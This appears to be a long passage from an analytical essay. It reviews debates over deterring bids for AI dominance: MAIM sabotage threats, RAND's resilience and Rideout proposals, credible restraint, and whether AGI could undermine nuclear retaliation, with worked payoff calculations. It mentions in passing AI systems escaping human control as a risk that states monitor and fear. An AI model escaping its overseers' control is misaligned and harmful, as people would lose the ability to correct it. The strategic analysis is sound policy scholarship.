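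The difference in timing affects what a saboteur has to prove. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, argued that MAIM could not match nuclear deterrence in the reliability of its retaliation or in showing who was responsible for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM depends on neither. The saboteur acts in response to the project, so it does not have to wait for an attack and identify the attacker. A developer who expects sabotage also has reason to hold back, even without knowing who would carry it out.

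This answer works for the general fear of sabotage but creates a problem for another part of the plan. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that if diplomacy fails, early attacks can serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack is a poor warning because if a training run fails for no obvious reason, its developers may blame a software fault and start again. Even if they suspect sabotage, they may not know who attacked or what the attacker wants. A government that wants to send a warning probably has to give up some of its deniability, and with it some of its protection against escalation.

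The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr raises a deeper objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026). He writes that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM would institutionalize the constant threat of such strikes. The objection is strong if an AI project resembles a missile submarine, which gave its owner no reason to strike first. It is weaker if the project could produce the means to disarm a nuclear state, because protecting it would then be more like protecting a first-strike weapon and would do little to reassure its rivals.

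### Whether the threat would deter a determined state

In March 2025, soon after the proposal appeared, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr questioned whether the proposal would deter anyone. They argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so a state might as well keep going and hope to escape attack.

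A simple calculation shows how much force this has. Let W be the value of winning the race, and let k be any extra punishment that a state suffers if its rivals stop it. A state that halts voluntarily gets 0. If s is the chance that its rivals stop it, racing is worth

(1 − s)W − sk.

The threat works only if this is less than 0, that is, if

s > W/(W + k).

If sabotage only destroys the project, k is 0 and the threshold is 1, so the state races even with a 99 per cent chance of failure. This is the simplest form of the RAND objection. If W is 100 and k is 5, rivals need a better than 95 per cent chance of stopping the project to deter the state. If k is also 100, they need just over 50 per cent.

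The ladder might help reach the higher figure, because it allows more than one attempt. Five independent attacks, each with an even chance of success, would together have a 97% chance of stopping the project. But the attacks probably would not be independent, because developers who survive one attack will prepare for the next.

Abecassis reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. He set out seven conditions for successful deterrence, including that the threatened losses must exceed what the other side hopes to gain. He also distinguished deterrence by denial, which convinces a state that it will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that retaliation would outweigh the benefits of success. MAIM relies mainly on denial, but MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project rather than end it. In the war games that Abecassis had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged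 each other's AI work, and both continued more slowly.

Sabotage is a weaker deterrent if it only delays success. Suppose that sabotage is certain, but the delay takes away only a fifth of the prize. The racing state still gets 80, so the threat fails unless the punishment, k, is above 80. A punishment that large would have to come from the top of the ladder, where governments attack things other than AI. Abecassis points out that this would turn a fairly stable form of deterrence into a much more dangerous one. The threat would also be harder to believe, because a government that punishes a nuclear-armed rival so heavily can expect to suffer heavily itself.

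Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. They argue that if a state were determined to build it at any cost, its rivals would escalate step by step, saving their most serious threats for the riskiest methods, such as a recursion. The state might then choose safer methods, and it would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it hardened its projects and refused to negotiate, its rivals would be surer of its intentions and could consider "sober next steps".

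This concession is substantial, because a threat that slows a racing state and pushes it towards less dangerous methods may be worth having but does not ensure that nobody will attempt to dominate. Hendrycks and Khoja do not think a state would race regardless of the consequences if it expected such a strong response. Under the inequality, this belief depends on a high chance of success, a heavy punishment, or some reason to value the prize less than its pursuers usually do.

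Fear of losing control could be such a reason. Suppose a government sees a one-in-five chance that its superintelligence will escape its control, and values the harm from that at 300. The prize falls from 100 to 20, and with k at 5 the threshold falls from 95 to 80 per cent. Leaders may also dislike risk more than the formula assumes. Abecassis accepts that the likely loss of a huge investment could deter them even when the odds favour racing, although he thinks fear or ambition could just as well make them reckless.

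What a state gets for stopping matters even more. The formula assigns a payoff of 0 to a state that halts, whatever its rivals do. Suppose instead that it expects its rivals to finish the race in its place, and that it would lose 100 from this whether it halted or they stopped it. Then even with k at 100, their sabotage needs about a 67 per cent chance of success to deter it, instead of 50. If halting brings an agreement worth 50, which the state would lose by racing, the threshold with k at only 5 drops from 95 per cent to about 48. So the threat deters much more effectively when it comes with a believable offer that both sides will stop. Delaney makes this point about China, which would probably provoke American escalation if it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. He expects that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own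 work in exchange.

### The risk of a hair trigger

Rehman and colleagues thought the threat of sabotage could make a crisis worse even if it deterred some projects. Neither government would know exactly when the other's AI had become dangerous, so each would watch for signs "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Rehman and colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which bad intelligence could start a war.

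The racing state would meanwhile have a reason to hurry. Mazarr notes that if it reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks, it can block an attack and so nullify its rival's threat. This gives the rival a use-or-lose incentive to attack early, because sabotage may be worthless once the AI is finished.

The danger depends on the speed of the last stage. Suppose a government sees a 40 per cent chance that its rival is making a real bid for dominance. Stopping a real bid is worth 100 to it, and attacking has a downside of 20. Attacking at once is worth 0.4 × 100 − 20, or 20. The government could wait a month to learn the truth and avoid a needless attack, but it might lose the chance to attack in the meantime. If that risk is 10 per cent, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.4 × (100 − 20), or about 29, so the government waits. If the risk is 50 per cent, waiting is worth only 16, so the government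 attacks even though it thinks the bid is probably not real.

Abecassis considers it plausible that a recursion could move too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time for disruption. This is also their best answer to the objection that the first state to finish can block the strike, but it depends on a forecast. If a recursion comes too late to serve as a redline, they would use inspections to support earlier redlines. Abecassis wants to set the redlines much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily, but some of the benefits of advanced AI would arrive later.

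Hendrycks and Khoja also say that their critics blame MAIM for dangers that belong to any race for superintelligence. Poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack early even if no one had proposed a doctrine. A state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. States would therefore do better with agreed steps and regular talks than by reacting in panic.

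That defence is convincing if states would otherwise be likely to attack. If Burdette and Demelash are right that preventive war is improbable, a doctrine under which governments prepare attacks and treat a rival's security measures as a warning could create some of the danger it was meant to manage. Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, instead propose making AI programmes able to survive an attack in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026).

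### Self-defence or coercion

Rehman and colleagues called the threat to sabotage another country's AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja disagree. They think the coercive state is the one that seeks total dominance, and that a rival threatening to sabotage its project is defending a balance of power. They admit that governments do not yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they argue that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they expect governments' views to change as officials understand the stakes.

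Sabotaging a powerful project is self-defence only if the threatened state is right about what the project will do and sabotage is a proportionate way to stop it. A government could call almost any foreign AI company a bid for dominance, especially since companies develop the same general abilities for commercial reasons. The argument also gives China the same right to sabotage as the United States, so an American official who likes MAIM as a way to restrain China would have to accept that it restrains the United States too. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that most frontier companies are planning for a recursion, and several of the leading ones are American, so American laboratories could be among the first legitimate targets.

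### Whether states already behave this way

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM both as the situation the leading AI powers are already in and as a policy for making it safer. The same authors wrote more cautiously in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the world "may soon enter" such a dynamic and that they expected it to become the default. Critics doubt that governments have the foresight this requires. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when much less is at stake.

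Delaney separates the forecast from the question of whether MAIM would be desirable. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These numbers are personal judgements, and they leave out the best outcome for MAIM, in which China's threat is so convincing that it never has to attack. According to IAPS, whether one should hope for MAIM depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help researchers make AI safe, and how one values a future that the United States shares with China.

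Mazarr saw little sign in 2026 that either government was thinking along these lines. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead. Most reports on Chinese views described a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. He added that a single clear threshold on the way to superintelligence could change this.

Official Chinese concern has since become more public. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's state security minister wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. This complaint falls far short of a threat to sabotage American AI.

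The think tank CNAS made the American proposal that month to consider strikes on Chinese data centres (OECD, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, 2026). In the report, *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes called on the United States to begin preparing drills in response to China's AI development, according to Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026). Such preparations would make an American threat more credible. But if the United States kept racing while threatening China, China would gain nothing by stopping, and the threat would have to work without the mutual restraint that makes MAIM most plausible.

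## The case for AI programmes that can survive an attack

A government that fears an attack on its AI programme can threaten revenge, or it can try to ensure that the attack would achieve little. Several RAND researchers emphasise the second approach, and they draw a different lesson from the Cold War than supporters of MAIM, the proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. In their view, nuclear peace came from forces that nobody could disarm. The danger came from bombers exposed to attack, which Wohlstetter had studied, and a large part of the remedy was submarines that an enemy could not find.

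Mazarr objects that MAIM inverts the logic of mutual assured destruction, and he calls guaranteed retaliation the true source of the Cold War peace. He grants that both superpowers toyed with first-strike weapons, but says their senior leaders always recognised that a large nuclear attack would be futile. "Always" is probably too strong, since American officials considered preventive attacks more than once. The argument requires only that leaders be more reluctant to attack when they can't disarm the victim, as the L1/L2 condition predicts.

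### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The first of its four elements is restraint and reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and could cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr does not expect promises alone to reassure two governments that trust each other so little, but he thinks later agreements could build on them.

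The United States would also gather as much intelligence as it could about Chinese AI, watch for systems escaping human control, and improve its ability to trace attacks. It would keep investing in AI and its uses, because a country that falls far behind may do something desperate.

Mazarr gives most weight to the remaining element, resilience. The United States would disperse and conceal parts of its AI industry, defend them against cyberattacks and missiles, and build spare capacity. It would also protect critical infrastructure, train the public, and prepare essential services to keep running when damaged. An attacker should expect retaliation by so many possible means that it could not imagine going unpunished.

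The plan is this broad because Mazarr expects AI to advance in many uneven steps. He worries less about a sudden bid for dominance than about a growing series of separate harms, such as an engineered pathogen or a cyberattack on infrastructure. Few of these would come from a rival great power, and attacking its data centres would not prevent them. Resilience would still be useful if he is wrong about the pace, but it would do much less to calm a government that expects another state to overpower it next year.

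Investing to avoid falling behind could also undermine promises of restraint. Even if two governments are roughly level, their precautions will look much like a race if each overestimates the other's progress.

### Riding out the arrival of AGI

In nuclear planning, commanders whose force can survive an attack and respond afterwards do not have to launch on warning. Frelinger and Mueller apply this idea to AI in their AGI Rideout strategy. They think an all-out race is dangerous because it rests on the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter adversaries' new AI-enabled weapons.

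Frelinger and Mueller intend Rideout to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and keep as many long-term options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it. A strategy of winning depends on several forecasts all being right. An unsigned blog review of their paper, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), lists five: the United States gets to AGI first, the benefits come quickly, rivals do not attack, the advantage lasts, and society copes with the disruption. If each had an independent four-in-five chance of coming true, all five would do so only about a third of the time. A strategy of slowing down works poorly if rivals carry on. Resilience has some value even if the forecasts are wrong or rivals do not slow down.

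According to the review, the measures include dispersed and hardened infrastructure, protection for key staff, and two new government bodies. One would help the country respond quickly to new threats, and the other would watch for dangerous uses of AI abroad. These details need some caution because the review is anonymous. The reviewer finds it contradictory that Frelinger and Mueller doubt states could tell when a rival was close to AGI but expect an agency to spot its dangerous applications in time. The tasks differ, though, because an armed force has to build and test a weapon, which may give spies more to find than a training run does.

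The reviewer's other main objection is harder to answer. If AI systems improve themselves fast enough, a country that survives the transition may only postpone its defeat, because its countermeasures will always arrive too late.

Resilient data centres would give China less reason to attack the United States. With countermeasures against Chinese AI weapons, the United States could expect to keep more of its position if it fell behind, so it would have less reason to attack China. In the earlier model of preventive war, such countermeasures raise q, the share that a declining state expects to keep.

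In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that a country could lose the race to advanced AI and still gain more from it than the winner over time, if it handled accidents and misuse better. Jackson is not writing about attacks by rival states, but a government that was behind and accepted his argument would have less reason to launch one.

RAND has since published a broader strategy called Freedom of Action. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises it as spending money now to keep American options open. The strategy includes both emergency plans for a crisis and technology for verifying possible agreements.

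### Protection, threats and rewards

Before Rideout, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorted the ways of averting an attack on AI development into three approaches: "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond", and "reassure and reward".

Protecting an AI programme lowers an attacker's chance of stopping it. Suppose an attack on a single data centre has an 80 per cent chance of stopping a project. If the work could continue at any one of four similar sites, the attacker would have to disable all four, and its chance of success would fall to about 41 per cent. This assumes that the four attacks succeed or fail independently, which would not be true of a cyberattack on software that all four sites share.

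A government pays for protection in advance, whether or not anyone attacks. Spare sites and strict security also slow the work, which will matter most to a government that badly wants to be first. Protecting only some targets may achieve little, because the attacker can choose another, and the targets include people as well as buildings and software. But protection does not depend on a rival believing a threat, and it works even if nobody can identify the attacker. Mueller also includes in this strategy striking the rival's means of attack first, which could start the war the strategy was supposed to prevent.

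Threatening to retaliate may be cheaper, since the United States already pays for armed forces designed to fight China, but the threats are hard to make believable. A missile campaign large enough to cripple American AI might plausibly bring a nuclear response, but a small or ambiguous cyberattack would not. Damaging the attacker's own AI in return may be too mild a punishment, because a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its weaker programme to cripple its rival's stronger one. A government can make heavier threats more believable by publicly committing to them or by placing data centres near civilians, where an attack would be more likely to escalate. It can also announce exact redlines, but a rival may then feel safe doing anything just short of them.

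The attacker may also hope to stay hidden. Suppose it gains 20 from a secret attack and would lose 100 if the victim retaliated. If the victim has a 30 per cent chance of identifying the attacker and would then retaliate half the time, the expected loss is only 15, so the attack is worthwhile. At an 80 per cent chance of identification, the expected loss is 40, which exceeds the gain. Mueller supports better attribution without reservation. He adds that an attack small enough to hide may also do less damage.

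A state may start a disastrous war if peace looks bad enough, and Mueller gives Japan in 1941 as an example. Rewards for staying at peace could include joint AI development, technology exchanges, or more openness about American plans. A government could even leave its own AI open to attack to reassure its rivals.

Sharing technology can strengthen a rival that later turns hostile, and either side may withdraw a reward or break an agreement. Mueller therefore prefers benefits that continue only while both sides behave well. Withdrawing a reward in response to sabotage also requires knowing who was responsible. Reputations change slowly, and Mueller expects foreign governments to believe American actions over American words.

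### What the United States could credibly promise

Hendrycks and Khoja claim that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of deliberately building trust. They use "restraint" to mean that the United States would not threaten an adversary's survival even if its AI made this easy.

Two things make such a promise hard to believe. Patell and Guest call the first the power shift problem. A penalty that matters today may be trivial to a government that has gained overwhelming power. The second is the type shift problem. Leaders and their aims change, so a government that sincerely intends restraint now may not show it later.

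Governments usually make promises believable by accepting some cost. Patell and Guest compare four kinds.

| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Possible example | Whether it would reassure a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge | If breaking the promise costs more than dominance is worth |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money for research into making AI respect other states' sovereignty | Not by itself |
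| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Funding the same research for years | Not by itself |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps the promise | Assets that a third party holds as a deposit | If the deposit is large enough |

A government cannot show that it is peaceful by spending money it cannot recover. An aggressive government gains more from avoiding a preventive war than a peaceful one does, because it also gets the chance to dominate later. It will therefore spend as much as a peaceful government would to look harmless.

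If dominance is worth G to an aggressive government, a penalty holds it back only if the penalty is at least G. Suppose the penalty is smaller. The rival must then estimate p, the chance that the United States will be aggressive once it has the power to dominate. Let c be what a preventive war would cost the rival and V what it would lose under American domination. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival does better to refrain from attacking as long as

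p < c/V.

If the rival counts war as a loss of 30 and domination as a loss of 100, it holds back while it thinks the probability of being dominated if it does not attack is below 0.3. Reassurance therefore does not have to be complete.

The requirement is even easier to meet if the rival doubts that AI could give anyone such power, or that the United States will get it. Suppose Chinese officials put an 80 per cent chance on each of three things: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States would then gain it, and that it would use it against them. The overall risk is about 51 per cent, enough in this example to justify an attack. If American restraint halved only the last figure, to 40 per cent, the overall risk would fall to about 26 per cent and they would wait. The promise of restraint also needs to last only until the rival catches up or the balance otherwise changes.

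Patell and Guest suggest starting with diplomacy. Private assurances prove little because they are easy to give, but regular contact would let American officials renew them and learn whether the other side believed them. The United States could also appoint officials with a record of restraint and write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how AI systems should behave. Congress could demand a larger role in decisions to use force and remove some of the exceptions that let presidents limit what it learns about covert action. It could also bar the Pentagon from restricting reports on secret AI weapons to a few legislators. Such rules might backfire if a rival took them as evidence that the weapons were coming.

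Their more speculative proposals would be harder to reverse. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that it would lose them if it broke its promise. It could build weapons that work only after an enemy attacks, or install a kill switch that would cut power to its own important military data centres if it struck first. Such measures are politically remote today, and Patell and Guest do not claim that the United States should adopt them.

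Technical and practical problems would remain. After rapid economic growth, even a huge deposit might look small. An aggressive United States might seize back its chips, but it would have to do so while attacking its rival, before the host country could destroy the chips. The rival would also need to know that there were no secret AI systems or unrestricted weapons.

### What a protected data centre protects

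Many of the strongest promises would work by leaving American AI open to punishment, whereas Mazarr and Mueller want to make it harder to attack. Mueller accepts that a state cannot maximise both. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, firmly favours vulnerability, with a deliberate regime of "mutually assured compute destruction".

The comparison with submarines is weakest here because a submarine protects only its owner's ability to retaliate, while a hardened data centre cannot retaliate but can keep training the AI that the rival fears. AI that could find submarines or intercept missiles would fail Schelling's test of a defensive weapon, however well its data centres were protected.

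In a world with AGI, nuclear-armed submarines may still come closest to playing the stabilising role they played in the Cold War. If China were confident that its nuclear forces could survive an attack, it would have less to fear from hardened American data centres. The United States would therefore have reason to want China's forces to stay safe if it hoped to protect its own AI without provoking an attack. Rideout's countermeasures are closer to Cold War practice than its protected data centres are, because the countermeasures are meant to stop a rival's AI from overpowering the country.

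Hendrycks and Khoja think that a bid for dominance can count as an act of war, and that heavy hardening and a refusal to negotiate would be signs of such a bid. Mueller advises the leading state to reduce any obvious weakness that might tempt an uneasy rival to attack, and points out that most protective measures add little offensive power. This is true of thicker walls and spare generators, but the objection remains that the AI they protect might add a great deal.

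Hardening an AI programme is less alarming to a rival if states that don't seek dominance would also do it. Suppose China sees a 30 per cent chance that an American programme is a bid for dominance, and then learns that the United States is hardening it. If a state seeking dominance would do this 90 per cent of the time and an ordinary state 30 per cent, China should raise its estimate to about 56 per cent. If ordinary states would do it 80 per cent of the time, to keep out thieves and saboteurs, the estimate should rise only to about 33 per cent. Widespread hardening would therefore make each case less alarming. MAIM has the opposite effect, because if states normally leave their projects exposed, one that protects them stands out.

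Suppose also that China gains 100 by stopping a real bid and loses 20 by attacking, and that an attack has an even chance of success until the work is finished. Attacking during construction is then worthwhile if China thinks the chance of a real bid is above 40 per cent, so it would attack in the case where hardening is rare and hold back where hardening is common. Once the work is finished, the chance of success falls to 10 per cent, and an attack is not worthwhile even if China is certain that the bid is real.

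Hardening an AI programme can provoke an attack while the work is under way and prevent one once it is finished. Governments therefore have reason to start early, before rivals think AGI is close. A government that waits for a crisis will be building its defences when its rivals are most suspicious and know they have little time left to act.

The RAND view is stronger if rivals expect AI to spread gradually and trust their own nuclear forces. They then have little reason to fear a protected programme, while an exposed one might tempt them because it is easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja have the better case if rivals expect the programme to end in domination or in an AI that nobody controls, and think they can still stop it. Hardening the programme would then remove the rivals' last chance to interfere.

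Concealment is the protective measure that is hardest to reconcile with reassuring rivals. Spare data centres make an attack less useful, and a state can still open them to inspection. Hidden data centres may also survive an attack, but a rival cannot check what the state is training in them if it cannot find them.

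## The case that nuclear retaliation would still deter a state with AGI

How much a rival should fear a protected AI programme depends on what the finished AI could do to the rival's nuclear weapons. James Fearon, whose work on commitment problems helps to explain preventive war, thinks it could do very little. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even a state with AGI could not reliably escape nuclear retaliation, so it could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival or force it to give up anything vital.

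If Fearon is right, a state would not gain enough from reaching AGI first to justify a preventive war by its rival. In the earlier model, a declining state is most tempted to fight when it expects to keep only a tiny share, q, of what the two sides are dividing. A state that can always destroy some of its rival's cities should expect to keep its territory and government however far it falls behind in AI, so q stays well above zero.

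### Wrestling matches and auctions

Like Schelling, Fearon thinks nuclear weapons changed war more because a state can use them on an enemy's population without first defeating its army than because of their explosive power. Before 1945, a country's safety depended on its armed forces, economy and allies, and the stronger side could win a war even if it cared less about the result. Between two states that can both retaliate, a serious confrontation is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent.

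North Korea is his main example. It has less than half of South Korea's population and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny. Without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally, it would be almost helpless against a determined major power, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion, and it has kept developing more despite the far larger American arsenal. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, use the same example in an interview with 80,000 Hours about their *Foreign Affairs* article on AI and nuclear deterrence. Winter-Levy puts the combined economic advantage of the United States and South Korea over the North at a thousandfold. It is hard to see why a ten-thousandfold advantage from an AI boom would succeed where a thousandfold one has failed. The example is an imperfect test because North Korea could also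 devastate Seoul with conventional missiles.

AI could change the result of such an auction only by changing what a side stands to lose. Suppose that a state loses v if it gives way and D if there is a nuclear war, and that its opponent gives way if war does not come. The state does better to stand firm as long as the risk of war is below v/D. A small dictatorship that would lose 60 by giving way and 100 in a war will accept a risk of up to 60 per cent. A great power that would also lose 100 in a war, but only 5 by giving way, will accept no more than 5 per cent, so it drops out first. Extra tanks, drones or money would not raise its limit by themselves. But if AI cut the great power's losses in a nuclear war from 100 to 8, its limit would rise to about 63 per cent, and it could outbid the dictatorship. The result therefore depends on whether AI could disarm the opponent or stop its missiles.

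The formula also implies that nuclear weapons do not protect interests for which a state would not risk a nuclear attack. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Ukraine did not matter enough to the United States for it to take that risk. They expect a state with AGI to win more wars of this kind, and perhaps to start more. If the United States lost the AGI race, it could still defend its own territory but might have to accept Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Fearon also accepts that AI might help a state seize territory that its opponent did not consider vital.

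A state with AGI would still gain something, and the gain might look large to governments that care a great deal about Taiwan. But it would be much smaller than domination, so a rival would accept much smaller losses to prevent it.

### What greater intelligence could not do

Fearon objects to debates in which AGI can do whatever a frightening scenario requires. If a government disconnects its nuclear command system from outside networks, someone can reply that the AI will brainwash or blackmail the people who run it. No government would have a reason to race to build an AI that powerful, because citizens could not trust even their own leaders with it. The only rational policy would be to destroy all such work everywhere. Fearon therefore asks what even a superintelligence could not do, or would find very hard.

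A superintelligence could not break the laws of physics or predict a random choice. If a general chose a line of attack, or a submarine captain a patrol route, by tossing a coin in private, no study of their past behaviour would reveal the choice before the order went out. A superintelligence also could not forecast the exact outcome of a complicated chain of events, because it would need far more information than anyone could collect.

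An attacker could not properly rehearse a disarming nuclear strike. The strike would happen once, against an enemy trying to defeat it, whereas engineers can improve an air traffic system because they see how it performs every day. An AI could simulate the strike, but the simulations would rest on assumptions about the enemy's forces. Fearon thinks AGI might improve forecasts of the outcome, but people would have great difficulty telling whether it had.

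These limits affect the attacker's confidence more than its chance of success. An attack that nobody could test might still work, but to launch it, a government would have to trust the AI's estimate with its own cities at stake. Lalwani doubts that a president would unquestioningly accept an AI's assurance that it had found every Chinese nuclear weapon, let alone act on it.

### A hundred targets

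Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to take away a rival's second strike. A state could destroy the weapons before the rival used them, stop the launch orders from getting through, or shoot down whatever the rival launched.

Destroying all of a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike requires extraordinary reliability. Suppose that an attacker has to destroy 100 targets, such as silos, submarines and mobile launchers, and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so at least one target will probably survive.

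| Chance of destroying each target | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 200 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 37% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 98% |

To be 99 per cent sure of complete success, the attacker needs a 99.99 per cent chance of success against each target. The defender can make this harder by adding targets, including decoys if the attacker cannot tell them from real weapons. A single surviving submarine may also be enough to retaliate, since it can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

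The attack might require fewer difficult steps if it came without warning. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that in peacetime most nuclear weapons are in known places. Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, and only a handful of submarines are at sea. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of finding each of four submarines would find all four about two-thirds of the time. It would still have to destroy the silos before the defender launched. The defender could make the attack much harder by sending more submarines to sea, which it would probably do in a crisis anyway.

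### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are hard to find because the ocean is vast and seawater blocks radar. Navies listen mainly for low-frequency sound, but the ocean distorts it and modern submarines make very little. Some are so quiet that they have collided with each other. AI might detect a submarine by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites, and it could then steer underwater drones to follow it.

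*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case that an attacker could find and track submarines. A large group of radar satellites could watch for the wakes that submarines sometimes leave on the surface. In clear weather, other satellites could use pulses of light to detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. Pimpale accepts that both methods would give only occasional sightings, and that an attacker would need underwater drones to keep track of the submarines.

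This is a serious weakness in the plan, because small drones have limited power and cannot easily send messages through water without revealing their position. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon until 2024, expects tracking on this scale to require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI (*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, 2026).

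The defender can also disrupt the search for its submarines by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or by jamming or sabotaging sensors. Russia and China can protect their submarines by keeping them close to home. Fearon mentions a suggestion that countries could even put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of anti-submarine forces. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

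That forecast depends on governments noticing the threat and responding. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realised. The submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. According to research that Winter-Levy cites, the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, although the United States never came close to being able to destroy its whole nuclear force.

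AI would be more useful for finding mobile launchers. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and software can learn to recognize Chinese missiles from parade photographs. In most public studies, an attacker that finds a launcher bombards the area around it with nuclear weapons, so an attacker that knew the launcher's position more precisely would need fewer warheads.

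The longer an attacker takes to strike a mobile launcher after sighting it, the larger the area the launcher could be in. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour over open ground could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres after ten minutes, and four times that area after twenty. If AI halved the delay, it would cut the area to a quarter, but the defender could cancel this gain by driving twice as fast. This is one reason Winter-Levy thinks that a state does not need AI as good as its rival's to protect itself. The state can also cover roads with netting, move launchers at night or under cloud, and build dummies. In a crisis it could attack its rival's satellites, though this might start a war.

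### Why more data may not settle the matter

A stronger argument against a disarming strike comes from computer science. In *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), Geist argues that no computer can reliably lift the fog of war. Lin's review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), explains Geist's two reasons.

One reason is that some of the data will be wrong, by accident or because the enemy has planted it. Software then needs a way to decide which reports to ignore, and it cannot safely learn this from the same doubtful reports. The other reason is computational complexity, or how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If satellites see 100 vehicles and each may be either a launcher or a decoy, there are about 10³⁰ possible combinations. A good program will not check them one by one, but for some problems of this kind the work still grows so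 quickly that no computer could finish in time, and extra data adds to the work even as it rules out wrong answers.

Lin accepts two limits to this argument. The mathematical results concern the hardest cases, which an attacker might never face. Software can also find an approximate answer much faster than a perfect one. An approximate answer would often be good enough on an ordinary battlefield, where a commander can miss a few tanks and still win. It is less useful for a splendid first strike, because a program that finds 95 of 100 launchers leaves the defender enough to retaliate. Winter-Levy is not sure that the problem is impossible in Geist's sense, though he expects it to remain very hard.

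The more persuasive part of Geist's argument does not depend on the mathematics. Lin explains that a state usually knows its own forces better than an attacker does, so it can simulate an attack and test decoys against it. The attacker has to plan without knowing which decoys it will meet. AI may therefore help the hiding side more than the searching side. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes Geist's idea of AI as a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective.

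### Orders that never arrive

An attacker would not have to find every submarine if it could stop them all from receiving orders. Getting those orders through is Wohlstetter's third hurdle, and here the calculation about 100 targets could be badly wrong, because it assumed that each attack succeeds or fails independently. If all the weapons depend on the same network, a single flaw in it could disable them all at once.

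Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a cyberattack will block every launch order for long enough to let the attacker find and destroy all the weapons. If the cyberattack fails, the attacker still has the earlier 37 per cent chance of destroying everything by force. Its total chance of success is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.37, or about 68 per cent. If the attacker instead had only a 90 per cent chance of destroying each target by force, its chance of destroying all 100 would be about 3 in 100,000 without the cyberattack, but still about 50 per cent with it. A single failure that disables every weapon at once could therefore make up for very poor performance against individual weapons.

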